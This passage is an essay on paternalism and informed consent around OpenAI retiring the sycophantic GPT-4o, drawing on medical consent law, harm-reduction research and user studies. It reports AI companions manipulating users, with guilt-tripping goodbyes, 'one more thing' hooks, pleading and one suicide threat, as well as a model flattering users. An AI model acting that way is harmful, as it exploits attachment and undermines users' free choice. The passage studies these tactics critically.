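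How a company refuses also matters. Paternalism doesn't have to involve force, as Feinberg shows with an example from Bernard Gert and Charles Culver. A dying woman asks her doctor about her son. The doctor knows he has just been killed but says he is doing well. When OpenAI began redirecting sensitive conversations, some of GPT-4o's supporters complained to Nolan that the company was moving them to GPT-5 "without consent or notification". Quietly substituting a safer model is closer to the doctor's lie than to an open refusal to sell, and it is harder to defend than a refusal because it leaves users with a false belief about what they are getting.

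Feinberg also describes managers who treat their workers like schoolchildren for profit, which he considers worse than interfering out of concern for them. The goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, include both preventing serious harm to users or others and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. A company may withdraw a product for fear of being sued, but it shouldn't then tell its customers that it did so purely for their sake.

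### The company designed the hazard

A neighbour who knows about Ruth's evenings and doesn't interfere is respecting her choice. OpenAI can't say the same of itself, because it would be selling her the thing that puts her at risk. Nolan reports that when critics attacked the company's plan to allow erotica for adults, Altman replied, "We are not the elected moral police of the world." That is a fair answer to someone who wants OpenAI to supervise adults' private lives, but a poor answer to a complaint about how the company trains its models, because OpenAI has to decide how much weight to give a user's thumbs-up, and no choice of weight is neutral.

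Feinberg's maxim protects designers as well as bystanders, as long as the customer has really consented. But Ruth's consent covers less than it seems to. A climber who accepts the danger of a cliff hasn't accepted a badly made rope. Similarly, Ruth may accept the risk of growing too fond of a warm companion without accepting that it will fail to detect when she is suicidal, if the company could fix that without making the companion less warm. Keeman and Keeman's results suggest that the company could, at least to some extent, because newer models detected crises better than GPT-4o and scored about the same for empathy.

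The seller's incentives matter too. Mill thought adults should be free to drink, but he considered it a real evil that alcohol dealers profit from excess, and he thought this justified state restrictions on them that would otherwise be unjustified. He also thought people should be free to gamble, but he was unsure whether they should be free to run a gambling house. A company selling Ruth a flat subscription earns more if she can't bring herself to cancel, though not for each extra hour she talks.

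OpenAI also had some idea of the risk from the start. The technology columnist Elgan points out in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) that the documentation for GPT-4o's release warned of over-reliance and dependence. A company that knows this owes its customers more than a neighbour does, including a serious attempt to remove the dangers that nobody wants.

### If OpenAI can protect teenagers, why not adults?

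In August 2026 OpenAI launched a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which blocks romantic chats and is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. Elgan calls this an admission of guilt, because it shows that the company knows which features make people dependent and can switch them off. In Elgan's view, OpenAI leaves them on for adults because dependence is profitable.

The teen version shows that OpenAI can build a more restricted product, but adults could still lose something by getting it. Elgan argues that the restrictions would not reduce ChatGPT's value as an informational tool. That may well be true, but Ruth doesn't use it as one. Almost six thousand people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, and Nolan quotes their description of it as "unique and irreplaceable". Even if they are wrong about whether it was good for them, they are probably right that they would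 miss it.

It makes more sense to judge the restrictions one at a time. Adults don't want a model that misses a suicidal crisis, so if the teen version is better at catching one, adults should get that improvement too. A ban on romantic chats is different, because many adults want them and know they are talking to software. A model's claims to have feelings fall between these two cases. If Ruth stays because she believes the model loves her, and it doesn't, her choice rests on a mistake, and correcting it doesn't override her will.

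Elgan concedes that the adult version already deflects conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that the teen version is only marginally stricter on them. This weakens the accusation on the most serious risks. The two versions differ mostly in how they handle sex and attachment, where adults disagree about what counts as harm. Elgan is also too quick to say that profit is the only possible explanation. Adults had already protested when OpenAI removed a warmer model, and a company that cared only about its users' freedom might have made the same decision. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by letting any adult turn on the teen restrictions, since nobody else would lose anything.

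### Agency and care in the Model Spec

OpenAI has tried to write down how its models should handle people like Ruth. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Two of the values bear directly on paternalism. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means leaving people better able to understand things, decide and act on their own. Care involves considering the situation of anyone affected, respecting applicable social and professional norms, and working reliably.

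These values often agree, but they conflict if Ruth tells the model to stop suggesting that she phone her sister. Respect for her choice is a reason to stop, while attention to her circumstances favors bringing it up again, because she is increasingly isolated. Obeying her now may also reduce her agency later, if the nightly praise is gradually making her worse at judging her own life.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the five values often conflict and quotes OpenAI's advice for such cases. The model should raise what the person may have overlooked and help them think, without treating its guess about their eventual decision as a decision they have made. It should not optimise for immediate approval, or decide privately what someone "really" wants, because the latter would risk "paternalism or worse". OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an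 angry email. Mowshowitz sums up the position as warning people and then letting them be idiots, which is close to what Mill thought friends should do.

This works well for an email, which involves one decision and a good moment to question it, but Ruth makes a small decision every evening. A warning each time would be unbearable, and a single warning in the first week would come before there was anything to warn her about. The hard part of her case is how often a model should raise the subject, which OpenAI's advice doesn't settle.

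The Spec is firmer on flattery. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, although it can take a side if they ask. Ruth could presumably ask for a sympathetic reading of her poems and get one, which would give her some of what she likes about the old model without making it the default for everyone. That probably wouldn't satisfy her, since praise is worth less when you have to ask for it. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

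None of this settles which models OpenAI should sell. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the company wrote that it values human autonomy and doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a reason for a model to obey Ruth in a conversation, but it doesn't help the company decide whether to keep offering her a model it already considers worse at looking after her.

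## What would informed consent to a riskier model require?

Ruth, the lonely bookkeeper who pays for a sycophantic model, could give informed consent to it, but clicking "I accept" would not be enough. She would have to know and understand the main risks, be well enough to decide, and decide without improper pressure. A company could meet most of these conditions for most adults on the day they sign up. Keeping the consent valid over the following months is much harder, because people fear these models could cause delusion and despair, and someone who is deluded or suicidal may be unable to consent.

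Informed consent comes from medicine and research, where a serious intrusion on a capable adult's body or private life is generally impermissible without it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, argue that the term has historically belonged only to those fields, and the medical rules don't bind a chatbot company. But a company that defends a riskier tier by saying its users accept the risk is relying on their consent, and doctors and judges have thought hard about when such consent is genuine. Like a doctor, the company also knows things about the danger that its customers can't easily find out.

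### What doctors have to tell patients

In February 1959 Jerry Canterbury, who was 19, had an operation on his spine for back pain. The next day he fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. His surgeon, William Spence, put the risk of paralysis from such operations at about 1% but had not told him about it. Spence later testified that telling patients about the risk might deter them from surgery they needed.

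In 1972, most American courts judged a doctor's disclosure by what doctors customarily told their patients. That year, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that test in *Canterbury v. Spence* and ordered a new trial. It held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to find it significant. Severity counts as well as likelihood, so a very small chance of death or serious disability may have to be disclosed. Doctors needn't list every remote danger, or dangers that everyone knows about, such as infection. They may withhold a risk if hearing about it would seriously harm the patient, but not because the patient might then refuse treatment.

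Nadine Montgomery's case in Scotland was similar. Her diabetes created a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. According to Serjeants' Inn's *Montgomery (Appellant) v Lanarkshire Health Board (Respondent)* (2016), a barristers' case note, the doctor didn't warn her because she would then have chosen a caesarean, which the doctor thought was not in her interest. The shoulders did get stuck, and her son was born with cerebral palsy.

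She won in the UK Supreme Court in 2015 (*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*). The judges adopted a test much like the American one, but added a rule from an Australian case in which a doctor hadn't warned a woman who was already blind in one eye of a risk to the other. Under that rule, a doctor must also disclose a risk that the particular patient would care about, if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that the patient would. The judges also said that the duty involves a dialogue, which a doctor can't replace by "routinely demanding her signature on a consent form".

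People who volunteer for research may need to know more than patients do, because they take on risks that their own care doesn't require. The Belmont Report gives this reason. An American national commission published it in 1979 after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Ruth is more like a volunteer than a patient in this respect, since she doesn't need the old model to get well and can easily switch to a safer one.

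### A valid form and a genuine choice

In an example from Faden and Beauchamp, nineteen-year-old Carol agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin. She has thought about it for years and understands it thoroughly, but her consent doesn't count legally because the local age of consent for surgery is 21. Faden and Beauchamp also describe a North Carolina law under which a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient who signed it did not. Satisfying an institution's rules for consent is therefore different from making a real decision, and a tick box is better suited to the first.

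Lawyers and ethicists usually divide informed consent into five elements. Disclosure means telling people what they need to know. Understanding means that they grasp it. Capacity is the ability to make this decision at this time. Voluntariness means that nobody has forced or improperly influenced the choice. Authorisation, the element Faden and Beauchamp care about most, means that people knowingly give permission and accept some responsibility for the result, instead of just going along with what someone in charge has proposed.

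Disclosure matters mainly because it helps people understand the risks. A psychiatrist who studies chatbots and delusions could give well-informed consent to a sycophantic model without any disclosure from the company that made it. But the company can't tell which customers already understand the risks, so it has to inform all of them.

### Disclosing risks that nobody has measured well

No company could give Ruth a figure like Spence's 1%, because nobody has measured the rate of injury, but a company should still tell her about the risk. The UK Supreme Court held that percentages alone can't decide whether a risk matters. Knowing that a danger is unmeasured may also affect someone's decision. A provider can tell users that the older model is worse at noticing a crisis, that its training rewarded answers people liked, and that nobody knows how many people it has hurt. It can also publish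 each model's actual rate of bad answers in hard test conversations, not just the percentage reductions that OpenAI gave.

Both courts also expected doctors to describe the alternatives. For Ruth, the obvious alternative is the default model set to a warmer style. She has tried the default and found it cold, but she may not know that she can adjust it.

The rule about the particular patient is harder to apply. A provider whose chatbot remembers earlier conversations may hold Ruth's own account of a manic episode ten years ago. A doctor who knew about that episode would have to bring it up. Many people would feel spied on if a chatbot company did the same, but a company that uses those memories to personalise its product can't easily claim not to know about them. A decent compromise would be to list the histories that may raise the risk, such as past psychosis or mania, and let users judge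 whether any apply to them.

The company's disclosures will also go out of date. GPT-5 improved so much between August and October 2025 that a comparison with GPT-4o that was fair in August would have been misleading by October.

### Hardly anyone reads the terms

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join a new social network called NameDrop, which didn't exist. Its privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read. A quick-join button let people skip it, and 74% did. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. 93% agreed to the terms, and 98% missed the clauses that let NameDrop share their data with employers and the National Security Agency and take their first-born child as payment.

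The consumer-law writer Jeff Sovern notes that the participants were undergraduates in a communications class. Older people don't seem to be much more careful, though. Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* describes a follow-up with 500 people aged 50 and over, most of whom accepted terms that would have required them to give up a kidney or another redundant organ.

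The study's reading times are stronger evidence than the absurd clauses that made it famous. Nobody expects to hand over a child, so people lose nothing by agreeing to do so, but the reading times show that most people can't have known what they were agreeing to.

People might still click past a warning about a riskier model, even though it could be much shorter than those terms and they would have more at stake. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar, 2016), a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, argues that length and complexity are only part of the problem, because people see any notice as an obstacle between them and what they came to do. GPT-4o's supporters badly wanted their model back, so they had more reason than a bored student to click through. Obar points out that millions of Canadians deal with their tax returns every year, but they are required to, and they can get help.

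Someone may also decide not to know the risks. The UK Supreme Court accepted that patients can decline to hear about risks, as long as they make that clear. A user could make it clear by clicking a button marked "I don't want to know the risks", but not by scrolling past a notice. The button would at least be an honest record of the user's choice, though a company that relied on it could no longer say that its users had weighed the danger.

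### Capacity can change during use

Capacity depends on the task and can change over time. Faden and Beauchamp give the example of a person with manic depression who can't decide about treatment in an acute manic phase but can at other times. Most adults who want a riskier model have the capacity to choose it. Loneliness doesn't make Ruth incompetent, and neither would a psychiatric diagnosis on its own.

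A surgical patient consents to a single operation, but a company offering a riskier model relies on the user's consent every time she uses it. Suppose Ruth agreed to the risks in January and has used the model every evening since. By June she hardly sleeps and believes that the model is passing on messages from her dead father. She would still choose it, probably with more conviction than before, but she may no longer be competent to make that choice. Nor did her agreement in January give the company permission to continue no matter what happened to her.

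*Technological folie à deux (2025)* argues that chatbots and mental illness can feed each other. Two of its authors, who work in British mental health clinics, report seeing this in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. Such observations can't show that a chatbot made anyone ill, since psychosis often begins without one, and early mania can itself lead a person to talk to a chatbot. But the problem with consent doesn't depend on the cause. Even if Ruth's illness had nothing to do with the model, she couldn't validly renew her consent until she recovered.

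The Belmont Report addresses a similar difficulty in research by recommending that whoever acts for participants who can't decide for themselves be able to watch the study and withdraw them. Ruth lives alone and has nobody to do this for her. The closest thing she has is a safety router. If the company explained the router in January and she agreed to it, using it in June wouldn't deceive her the way switching models without telling them deceived GPT-4o's users.

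A router will also flag some people who are well, so its response should be mild at first. The company should tell the user about the switch, limit it to that conversation, and let them return to the riskier model later. It would need much better evidence before shutting someone out for weeks.

### Pressure at the moment of leaving

The Belmont Report distinguishes coercion, which uses threats, from undue influence, which uses excessive rewards or other improper overtures. It also expects researchers to tell participants that they can withdraw at any time. This matters for a chatbot subscription because a user's consent means little if the product makes it hard to leave.

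In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in conversations with six apps and say it was leaving after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people checked each reply for six tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or writing as if the user couldn't leave without permission.

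| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can evidently do without them. The study doesn't establish whether the other companies designed the tactics or they emerged from training.

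To test the tactics, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a neutral farewell, people sent another 0.23 messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. When it pleaded that it existed only for them, they sent 0.93 messages. People stayed out of curiosity or wrote back out of annoyance, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Among 250 people who carried on after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite.

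In another of the team's experiments, people said they would be more likely to abandon an app whose chatbot tried to restrain them or begged them to stay. The "one more thing" reply had no such effect. A company that cared only about engagement would therefore choose the tactic that users object to least, and customer complaints would not expose it. However, De Freitas (2026) reports in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a summary for a Harvard webinar, that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a chat when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. A warning about the tactic might therefore weaken it.

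This is good evidence that a chatbot's parting words can keep people from leaving for a minute or two, but much weaker evidence that they keep people subscribing for months. The researchers deliberately left out general assistants such as ChatGPT, so their figures don't show that GPT-4o did either.

Longer relationships can involve much heavier pressure. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in romances with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Some companions had claimed to need the user's care or begged for love, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. A sample this small, recruited partly through online forums, can't show how common such behaviour is. But if a human partner threatened suicide, few people would say the decision to stay was made freely,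 and a user who half believes in the companion's feelings is in a similar position.

### Does attachment undermine the choice?

Users may find a model very hard to give up even if it never begs them to stay. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that companions elicit unusually strong attachment because they combine apparent empathy and validation with constant availability. Users can become attached without being mistaken about what the software is. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), a 23-year-old Replika user doubted that the chatbot was alive but would still have hesitated to delete the app, because that would have felt like "killing it".

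One could conclude that an attached user's consent is worthless, because the renewal offer looks a lot like undue influence. The company sold the product that created the attachment, and it asks the user to renew while the thought of losing the model is painful.

The reply is that people validly consent to things they are attached to. They renew their marriage vows, stay in villages with no jobs, and pay for expensive surgery on an old dog. The dog's owners choose the surgery because they love the dog, and we don't say that this love makes them unable to consent. Faden and Beauchamp require a choice to be substantially free from control by other people, and a choice made out of strong feeling can meet that requirement.

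I find this reply persuasive as far as it goes, but it doesn't cover every case.

 

Attachment is a problem when the user wants to be rid of it, or when the seller uses it to pressure them. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions (2026)* analysed posts by users of Character.AI and found emotional dependency in about a fifth of them. Some of those users called it an addiction, and one wrote of having "had enough" of it. That person's consent deserves less weight than Ruth's, if she is content. Ruth's consent would also deserve less weight if the company had threatened to delete her companion that night unless she accepted new terms. The company may have no duty to keep selling the model, but a frightened customer with little time to decide is unlikely to weigh the risks well.

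For the same reason, the company should ask about renewal on the ordinary settings page, with no comment from the riskier model.

### Tests, waiting periods and renewals

A short comprehension test would deal with the problem of unread terms. The Belmont Report recommends such tests in some cases and says the duty to check understanding grows with the risk. For Faden and Beauchamp, one consent rule is better than another, all else being equal, if it produces more genuine consents, turns away fewer people who have made a real decision, and lets through fewer who haven't.

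In an invented example, 1,000 people want the older model and 800 of them understand the risks. A tick box admits everyone, including the 200 who don't understand. A three-question test admits 760 of the 800 and 60 of the 200. The test wrongly admits 140 fewer people but wrongly excludes 40, so neither rule is better in every respect. If people could read an explanation and try again, most of the 40 would get in and some of the 200 would learn what they had missed, but others would guess until they passed. Even passing without guessing shows only that people know the facts, which Goodin's smokers also knew.

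A cooling-off period delays access after a user requests it. Some medical rules require a day's wait, which would barely inconvenience a new user and would give someone who asked on a bad night time to reconsider. A day would be too short to help someone in a manic episode that lasts for weeks. The wait could distress someone who has just lost a model they love, so it makes more sense before a first subscription than in the middle of an established one.

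Renewed consent suits harms that build up slowly. Every three months, for example, the company could show a user how many hours they have spent with the model and how many of those were after midnight, report any new evidence about its risks, and ask if they want to continue. It should also ask after any significant update. Someone who consented to GPT-4o in January 2025 had not consented to the flattering version released under the same name in late April. But if the company asks too often, people will agree without reading, as they do with terms of service.

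### Instructions written while well

Some people with recurring mental illness write an advance directive, which states how they want others to treat them in a crisis. *The Agony of Opacity (2025)* proposes adapting the idea to chatbots. When people start using one for mental health support, the interface would help them describe their crisis patterns, the resources they prefer and the relationships they value. The chatbot could later use these descriptions to suggest a friend or another offline source of help.

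That proposal is a nudge that users could ignore. A stronger version would let them bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. Ruth might write in January: "If I say that I've hardly slept for three nights and that I'm getting secret messages, move me to the default model for two weeks, even if I object." If she says those things in June and objects to the move, the company has to decide whether to follow her January instruction or her current wishes.

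If Ruth is ill, her January instruction should take priority, because she wrote it for this situation when she could think clearly. If she is well, and the messages come from a detective story she is writing, she should be free to change her mind like anyone else. The company therefore still has to judge her capacity, but the instruction makes a mistake less serious. Ruth chose the trigger and the remedy herself, and a mistaken switch would only move her to a different chatbot for two weeks. She could reduce the harm further by authorizing her sister to end the switch early.

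Such an instruction is also much easier to defend than a contract that permanently gives away a person's freedom, because it lasts only a short time and Ruth can revoke it whenever she is well. Its main weakness is that it mainly helps people who can predict their own crises. Someone who has had two manic episodes may know the warning signs well, but a person heading for a first episode has no reason to write an instruction. It also wouldn't stop Ruth from using another company's app.

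### A consent screen for Ruth

Here is a screen that a company might show her, with invented test results:

> **You have chosen Model A, an older model.**
>
> In hard test conversations about suicide, Model A gave a bad answer 20 times in 100. Our default model did so 10 times in 100. We don't know how often a bad answer leads to injury.
>
> Model A often agrees with people when they are wrong. It may tell you that you don't use it too much when you do. Some people come to depend on it. Take particular care if you have ever had psychosis or mania.
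>
> You can use the default model with a warmer style instead.
>
> If a conversation suggests that you are in danger, we will move it to the default model and tell you.
>
> **Which model more often gave bad answers about suicide?** Model A / the default / no difference
>
> Your permission covers this version for 90 days. You can end it at any time in settings.
>
> **Use the default model** / **Allow Model A for 90 days**

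The table compares it with a single box that reads "I am an adult and I accept the risks".

| Element | Single box | Longer screen |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Fails: it names no risk | Largely meets it, including the alternative and what nobody knows |
| Understanding | No evidence | Some evidence, from one question |
| Capacity | Shows only a claimed age | No evidence about her state now or later |
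| Voluntariness | No evidence | Easy exit, but no check on outside pressure or unwanted attachment |
| Authorisation | A click, with no clear scope | Clear permission for one version and a fixed time |

The longer screen is an improvement. If Ruth reads it on a calm Sunday, answers correctly and still wants Model A, it would be hard to say she hasn't consented. Whether her click would also stop her from suing is a separate legal question.

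Adding more text to the consent form wouldn't establish whether a user has the capacity to consent. Even if a perfect screen showed in January that Ruth could decide for herself, she might lose that ability by June, so the company would have to keep checking her conversations for signs that she had. A waiver that switched off the router would remove her main safeguard for the time when her consent may no longer be valid.

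## Are users better off if the riskier model is withdrawn or kept?

Nobody has measured whether GPT-4o's users are better or worse off without it. Many were distressed to lose it, and some had used it for work. A common argument for supplying something risky is that users will otherwise turn to something worse. That argument is weaker for GPT-4o than for heroin, because the most convenient replacement was a newer model that handled crises better. Evidence from drug policy better supports withdrawing such a model slowly than keeping it permanently.

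### What users said they lost

When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025, some users complained about losing a tool they used for work, and others about losing emotional support. Gizmodo's *It Took Just 24 Hours of Complaints* quotes a two-year subscriber who used GPT-4o for creative ideas, another model for logic and a third for writing, and who cancelled when OpenAI removed them all overnight. Another user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods" of their life.

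In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) used 1,482 English posts that carried the campaign's hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025 to estimate how common each complaint was. Two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described practical dependence on it, and 6% did both. Well over half fitted none of the study's categories. Attached users often treated the model as a particular individual, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

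The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few busy campaigners could have shifted these percentages a lot. In a separate sample of 150 posts and comments from the first 48 hours, Naito's *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found attachment in 78% of the Japanese ones and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, which is possible, but a sample this small and chosen by keyword can't establish that. Both samples also miss people who barely noticed the change, since they had no reason to post.

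Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts over eight months. About 23,000 of the posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the way the model talked, and 28% the lack of an equivalent (a post could count twice). GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked its sorting by reason against one human reader on 200 posts. The campaign's case file, by the #Keep4o Community (2026), covers the same number of posts from the same months but puts the lack of an equivalent at 18%. The percentages are therefore rough, but relationships were the most common reason in both counts.

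Part of the anger was about how OpenAI removed the model. In Lai's sample, 52% of the posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", also appealed to users' rights, compared with 15% of the rest. Only 31 posts used such wording, though, and writing "forced" is already close to complaining about rights. Complaints about lost choice had no clear link to expressions of grief, so better notice might have calmed the protest without doing much for people who had lost a companion. More encouragingly, in an experiment that *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) reviews, people who were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than people whose interaction stopped suddenly, and the difference was greatest for the most attached.

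People also protest the removal of models that nobody considers unusually dangerous or loved. In *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, Blake (2026) reported in November that fans of GPT-5.6 were calling its retirement "painful" and its replacement inferior. Such complaints show that people wanted to keep a model, but they are poor evidence of whether it was good for them.

### The campaigners' survey

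For their *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, Duchesne and Xu (2025) asked users how they were doing. They recruited through the campaign's hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT, and 645 people gave usable answers in December 2025, while paying users still had GPT-4o. Duchesne and Xu disclose that they belong to the campaign and rely on the model, and they warn against generalising from their sample to average ChatGPT users.

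Respondents rated their wellbeing and functioning from 1 to 10 for three periods: before GPT-4o, while they had stable access, and after 7 August 2025. Among current users with a disability or health condition, ratings rose by 4.1 points with stable access and then fell by 4.1. In this group, 90% had tried to replace GPT-4o for needs related to their condition, and 95% of those who tried had found nothing adequate.

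Those ratings rely on memory, and the respondents were campaigning to bring back the time they were remembering. The fall is also hard to explain, because these respondents still had GPT-4o when they answered, although the safety router was interrupting some of their conversations. Users without conditions reported a rise of 3.0 points and a fall of 3.8, which would leave them worse off than before they tried the model. Perhaps an interrupted relationship hurts more than never having had one, or perhaps people gave low scores because they were angry.

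The result on replacements is biased because Duchesne and Xu asked current GPT-4o users about them, and anyone who had found a good replacement had likely stopped using GPT-4o. Among people who had already left ChatGPT, 34% of those who had used GPT-4o mainly for accessibility had found a suitable alternative, compared with 49% of the others.

Duchesne and Xu also compare GPT-4o's benefits to those of antidepressants, which is a mistake. Their figure measures how closely people's improvement tracked their reliance on the model. Antidepressant trials compare patients who get the drug with patients who get a placebo, but everyone in the survey used GPT-4o, so there was no comparison group. The survey is still decent evidence that hundreds of people sincerely believe GPT-4o helped them, and some of them are probably right.

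### Replika's removal and partial return

A similar withdrawal took place in early February 2023, when the American company Luka abruptly blocked the erotic role-play available to paying users of its companion app, Replika. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Ciriello and colleagues (2024), whose case study Lai summarises, found that users experienced the change as their companion's death and felt betrayed. De Freitas and colleagues, in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), found that many users felt their companion's identity had ended, and that this feeling was associated with mourning and a lower opinion of the new version. This sense of loss helps explain why GPT-4o's users took little comfort from hearing that GPT-5 was better.

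In late March, Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, let users who had joined before 1 February, and only them, switch back to the old version. This gave existing users their companions back without exposing anyone new to it. OpenAI, by contrast, offered GPT-4o to every paying subscriber in August 2025, including people who had never used it.

Replika's users were relieved, but that doesn't show that the restored version was good for them in the long run. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how users who returned to it and users who didn't were doing a year later.

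### When supplying a risky thing reduces harm

Harm reduction lowers the damage from a risky practice without requiring people to stop it. It became widespread in the 1980s, when health workers tried to slow the spread of HIV by giving clean needles to people who injected drugs. A nurse who disapproves of heroin can still hand over a needle, believing that the person will inject anyway and that a clean needle is better than a shared one.

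The argument therefore depends on assumptions that could be false. If people would otherwise stop, supplying them prolongs the harm. Even if they would continue, the supplied version has to be safer than the one they would find themselves. If it is still dangerous, it should come with help, such as a nurse who can treat an overdose or offer a place in treatment.

Some people think it is wrong to help anyone do something harmful, whatever that person would otherwise do. I think this objection is weak against the nurse, who didn't make the heroin and earns nothing from it. It is stronger against a company that designed the risky product and charges for it. But even that company should care about what happens to its customers after it stops selling the product.

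Suppose OpenAI withdraws the model used by Ruth, the lonely bookkeeper. She might settle for the default model, subscribe to a companion app with fewer safeguards, or give up chatbots and spend her evenings alone or perhaps at choir practice. The harm-reduction argument for keeping her model holds only if the likely alternatives are worse for her.

### Prescribed heroin

Several countries have tested an extreme form of the idea by giving heroin to people addicted to it. *Medical prescription of heroin to treatment resistant heroin addicts* (van den Brink et al., 2003) reports two randomised trials with 549 people in the Netherlands, one of inhaled heroin and one of injected heroin. *Diacetylmorphine versus Methadone for the Treatment of Opioid Addiction* (Oviedo-Joekes et al., 2009) compares injected heroin with oral methadone in 226 Canadians. The English RIOTT trial (Strang et al., 2010)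 randomly assigned 127 people to injected heroin, injected methadone or oral methadone. Nearly all the participants had been addicted for years, and earlier treatment had failed them.

| Trial | Outcome | With prescribed heroin | Oral methadone only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Brink, inhaled | Health or social functioning clearly better at 12 months | 50% | 27% |
| Van den Brink, injected | Health or social functioning clearly better at 12 months | 56% | 31% |
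| Oviedo-Joekes | Still in treatment at 12 months | 88% | 54% |
| Strang | Mostly free of street heroin in months 4 to 6 | 72% | 27% |

These large effects from randomised trials are strong evidence that supplying a dangerous drug can help the people who take it. But patients injected at a clinic, under supervision. In the Canadian trial, ten patients overdosed on the prescribed heroin and six had seizures, and staff were there to treat them. The trials tested heroin together with this care, so they don't support selling heroin to people to take home.

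The Dutch researchers also found that 82% of the 115 people who had responded to prescribed heroin deteriorated rapidly after doctors stopped it. A provider that starts or resumes supplying something people depend on takes on some responsibility for how the supply ends.

### OxyContin and the move to heroin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that many Americans misused by crushing the tablets to get the full dose at once. In August 2010 its maker replaced it with a version that was hard to crush. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states where misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Soon after the change, heroin deaths began to rise most where misuse had been highest, as would be expected if the new tablet pushed people towards heroin.

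The researchers estimate that the reformulated OxyContin tablet explains up to 80% of the threefold rise in American heroin deaths that followed, and they found little sign that it reduced overdose deaths overall. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) concluded that each prescription opioid death the change prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

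Neither study followed individuals from one drug to the other, and governments were also restricting opioids in other ways at the time. Still, the timing and the pattern across states are hard to explain unless users switched to heroin. The reformulation left these users worse off because heroin was cheap, easy to find and more dangerous than the drug it replaced.

### Tapering long-term patients

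Doctors also came under pressure to cut the doses of patients who had taken opioids for years. *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids* (Agnoli et al., 2021) used insurance and medical records to study 113,618 Americans on stable, high doses. It counted a cut of at least 15% as a taper. After a taper, patients had 9.3 emergency or hospital visits for overdose or withdrawal per 100 patients a year, compared with 5.5 without one. Visits for depression, anxiety or attempted suicide were more than twice as common, at 7.6 compared with 3.3. Patients whose doses were cut faster had more of both kinds of visit.

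Because this wasn't a randomised trial, doctors may have cut doses in response to signs of trouble, in which case the trouble explains some of the later crises. The researchers adjusted for many differences between patients but couldn't rule this out. The study is best read as a warning that withdrawing something dangerous can also be dangerous, particularly when it happens fast. It doesn't show whether the patients should have started on high doses, or whether anyone else should.

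The comparison with chatbots is loose, since opioids cause physical dependence and can kill by stopping a person's breathing, and chatbots do neither. The studies can't predict how many people will be hurt when a company retires a model, but they suggest asking what users will switch to and how quickly they will have to switch.

### Where did GPT-4o's users go?

Some of them kept using GPT-4o. Until 3 April 2026, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use it in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT built for a particular purpose, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Anyone who set up developer access, or used an app built on it, could continue for longer. In August 2025 Willison had predicted "a small but determined rush" to such apps. 量子位 reports that BlueBeba, the campaigner who wants OpenAI to publish the model's weights, was still using GPT-4o for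 a live video conversation in October 2026.

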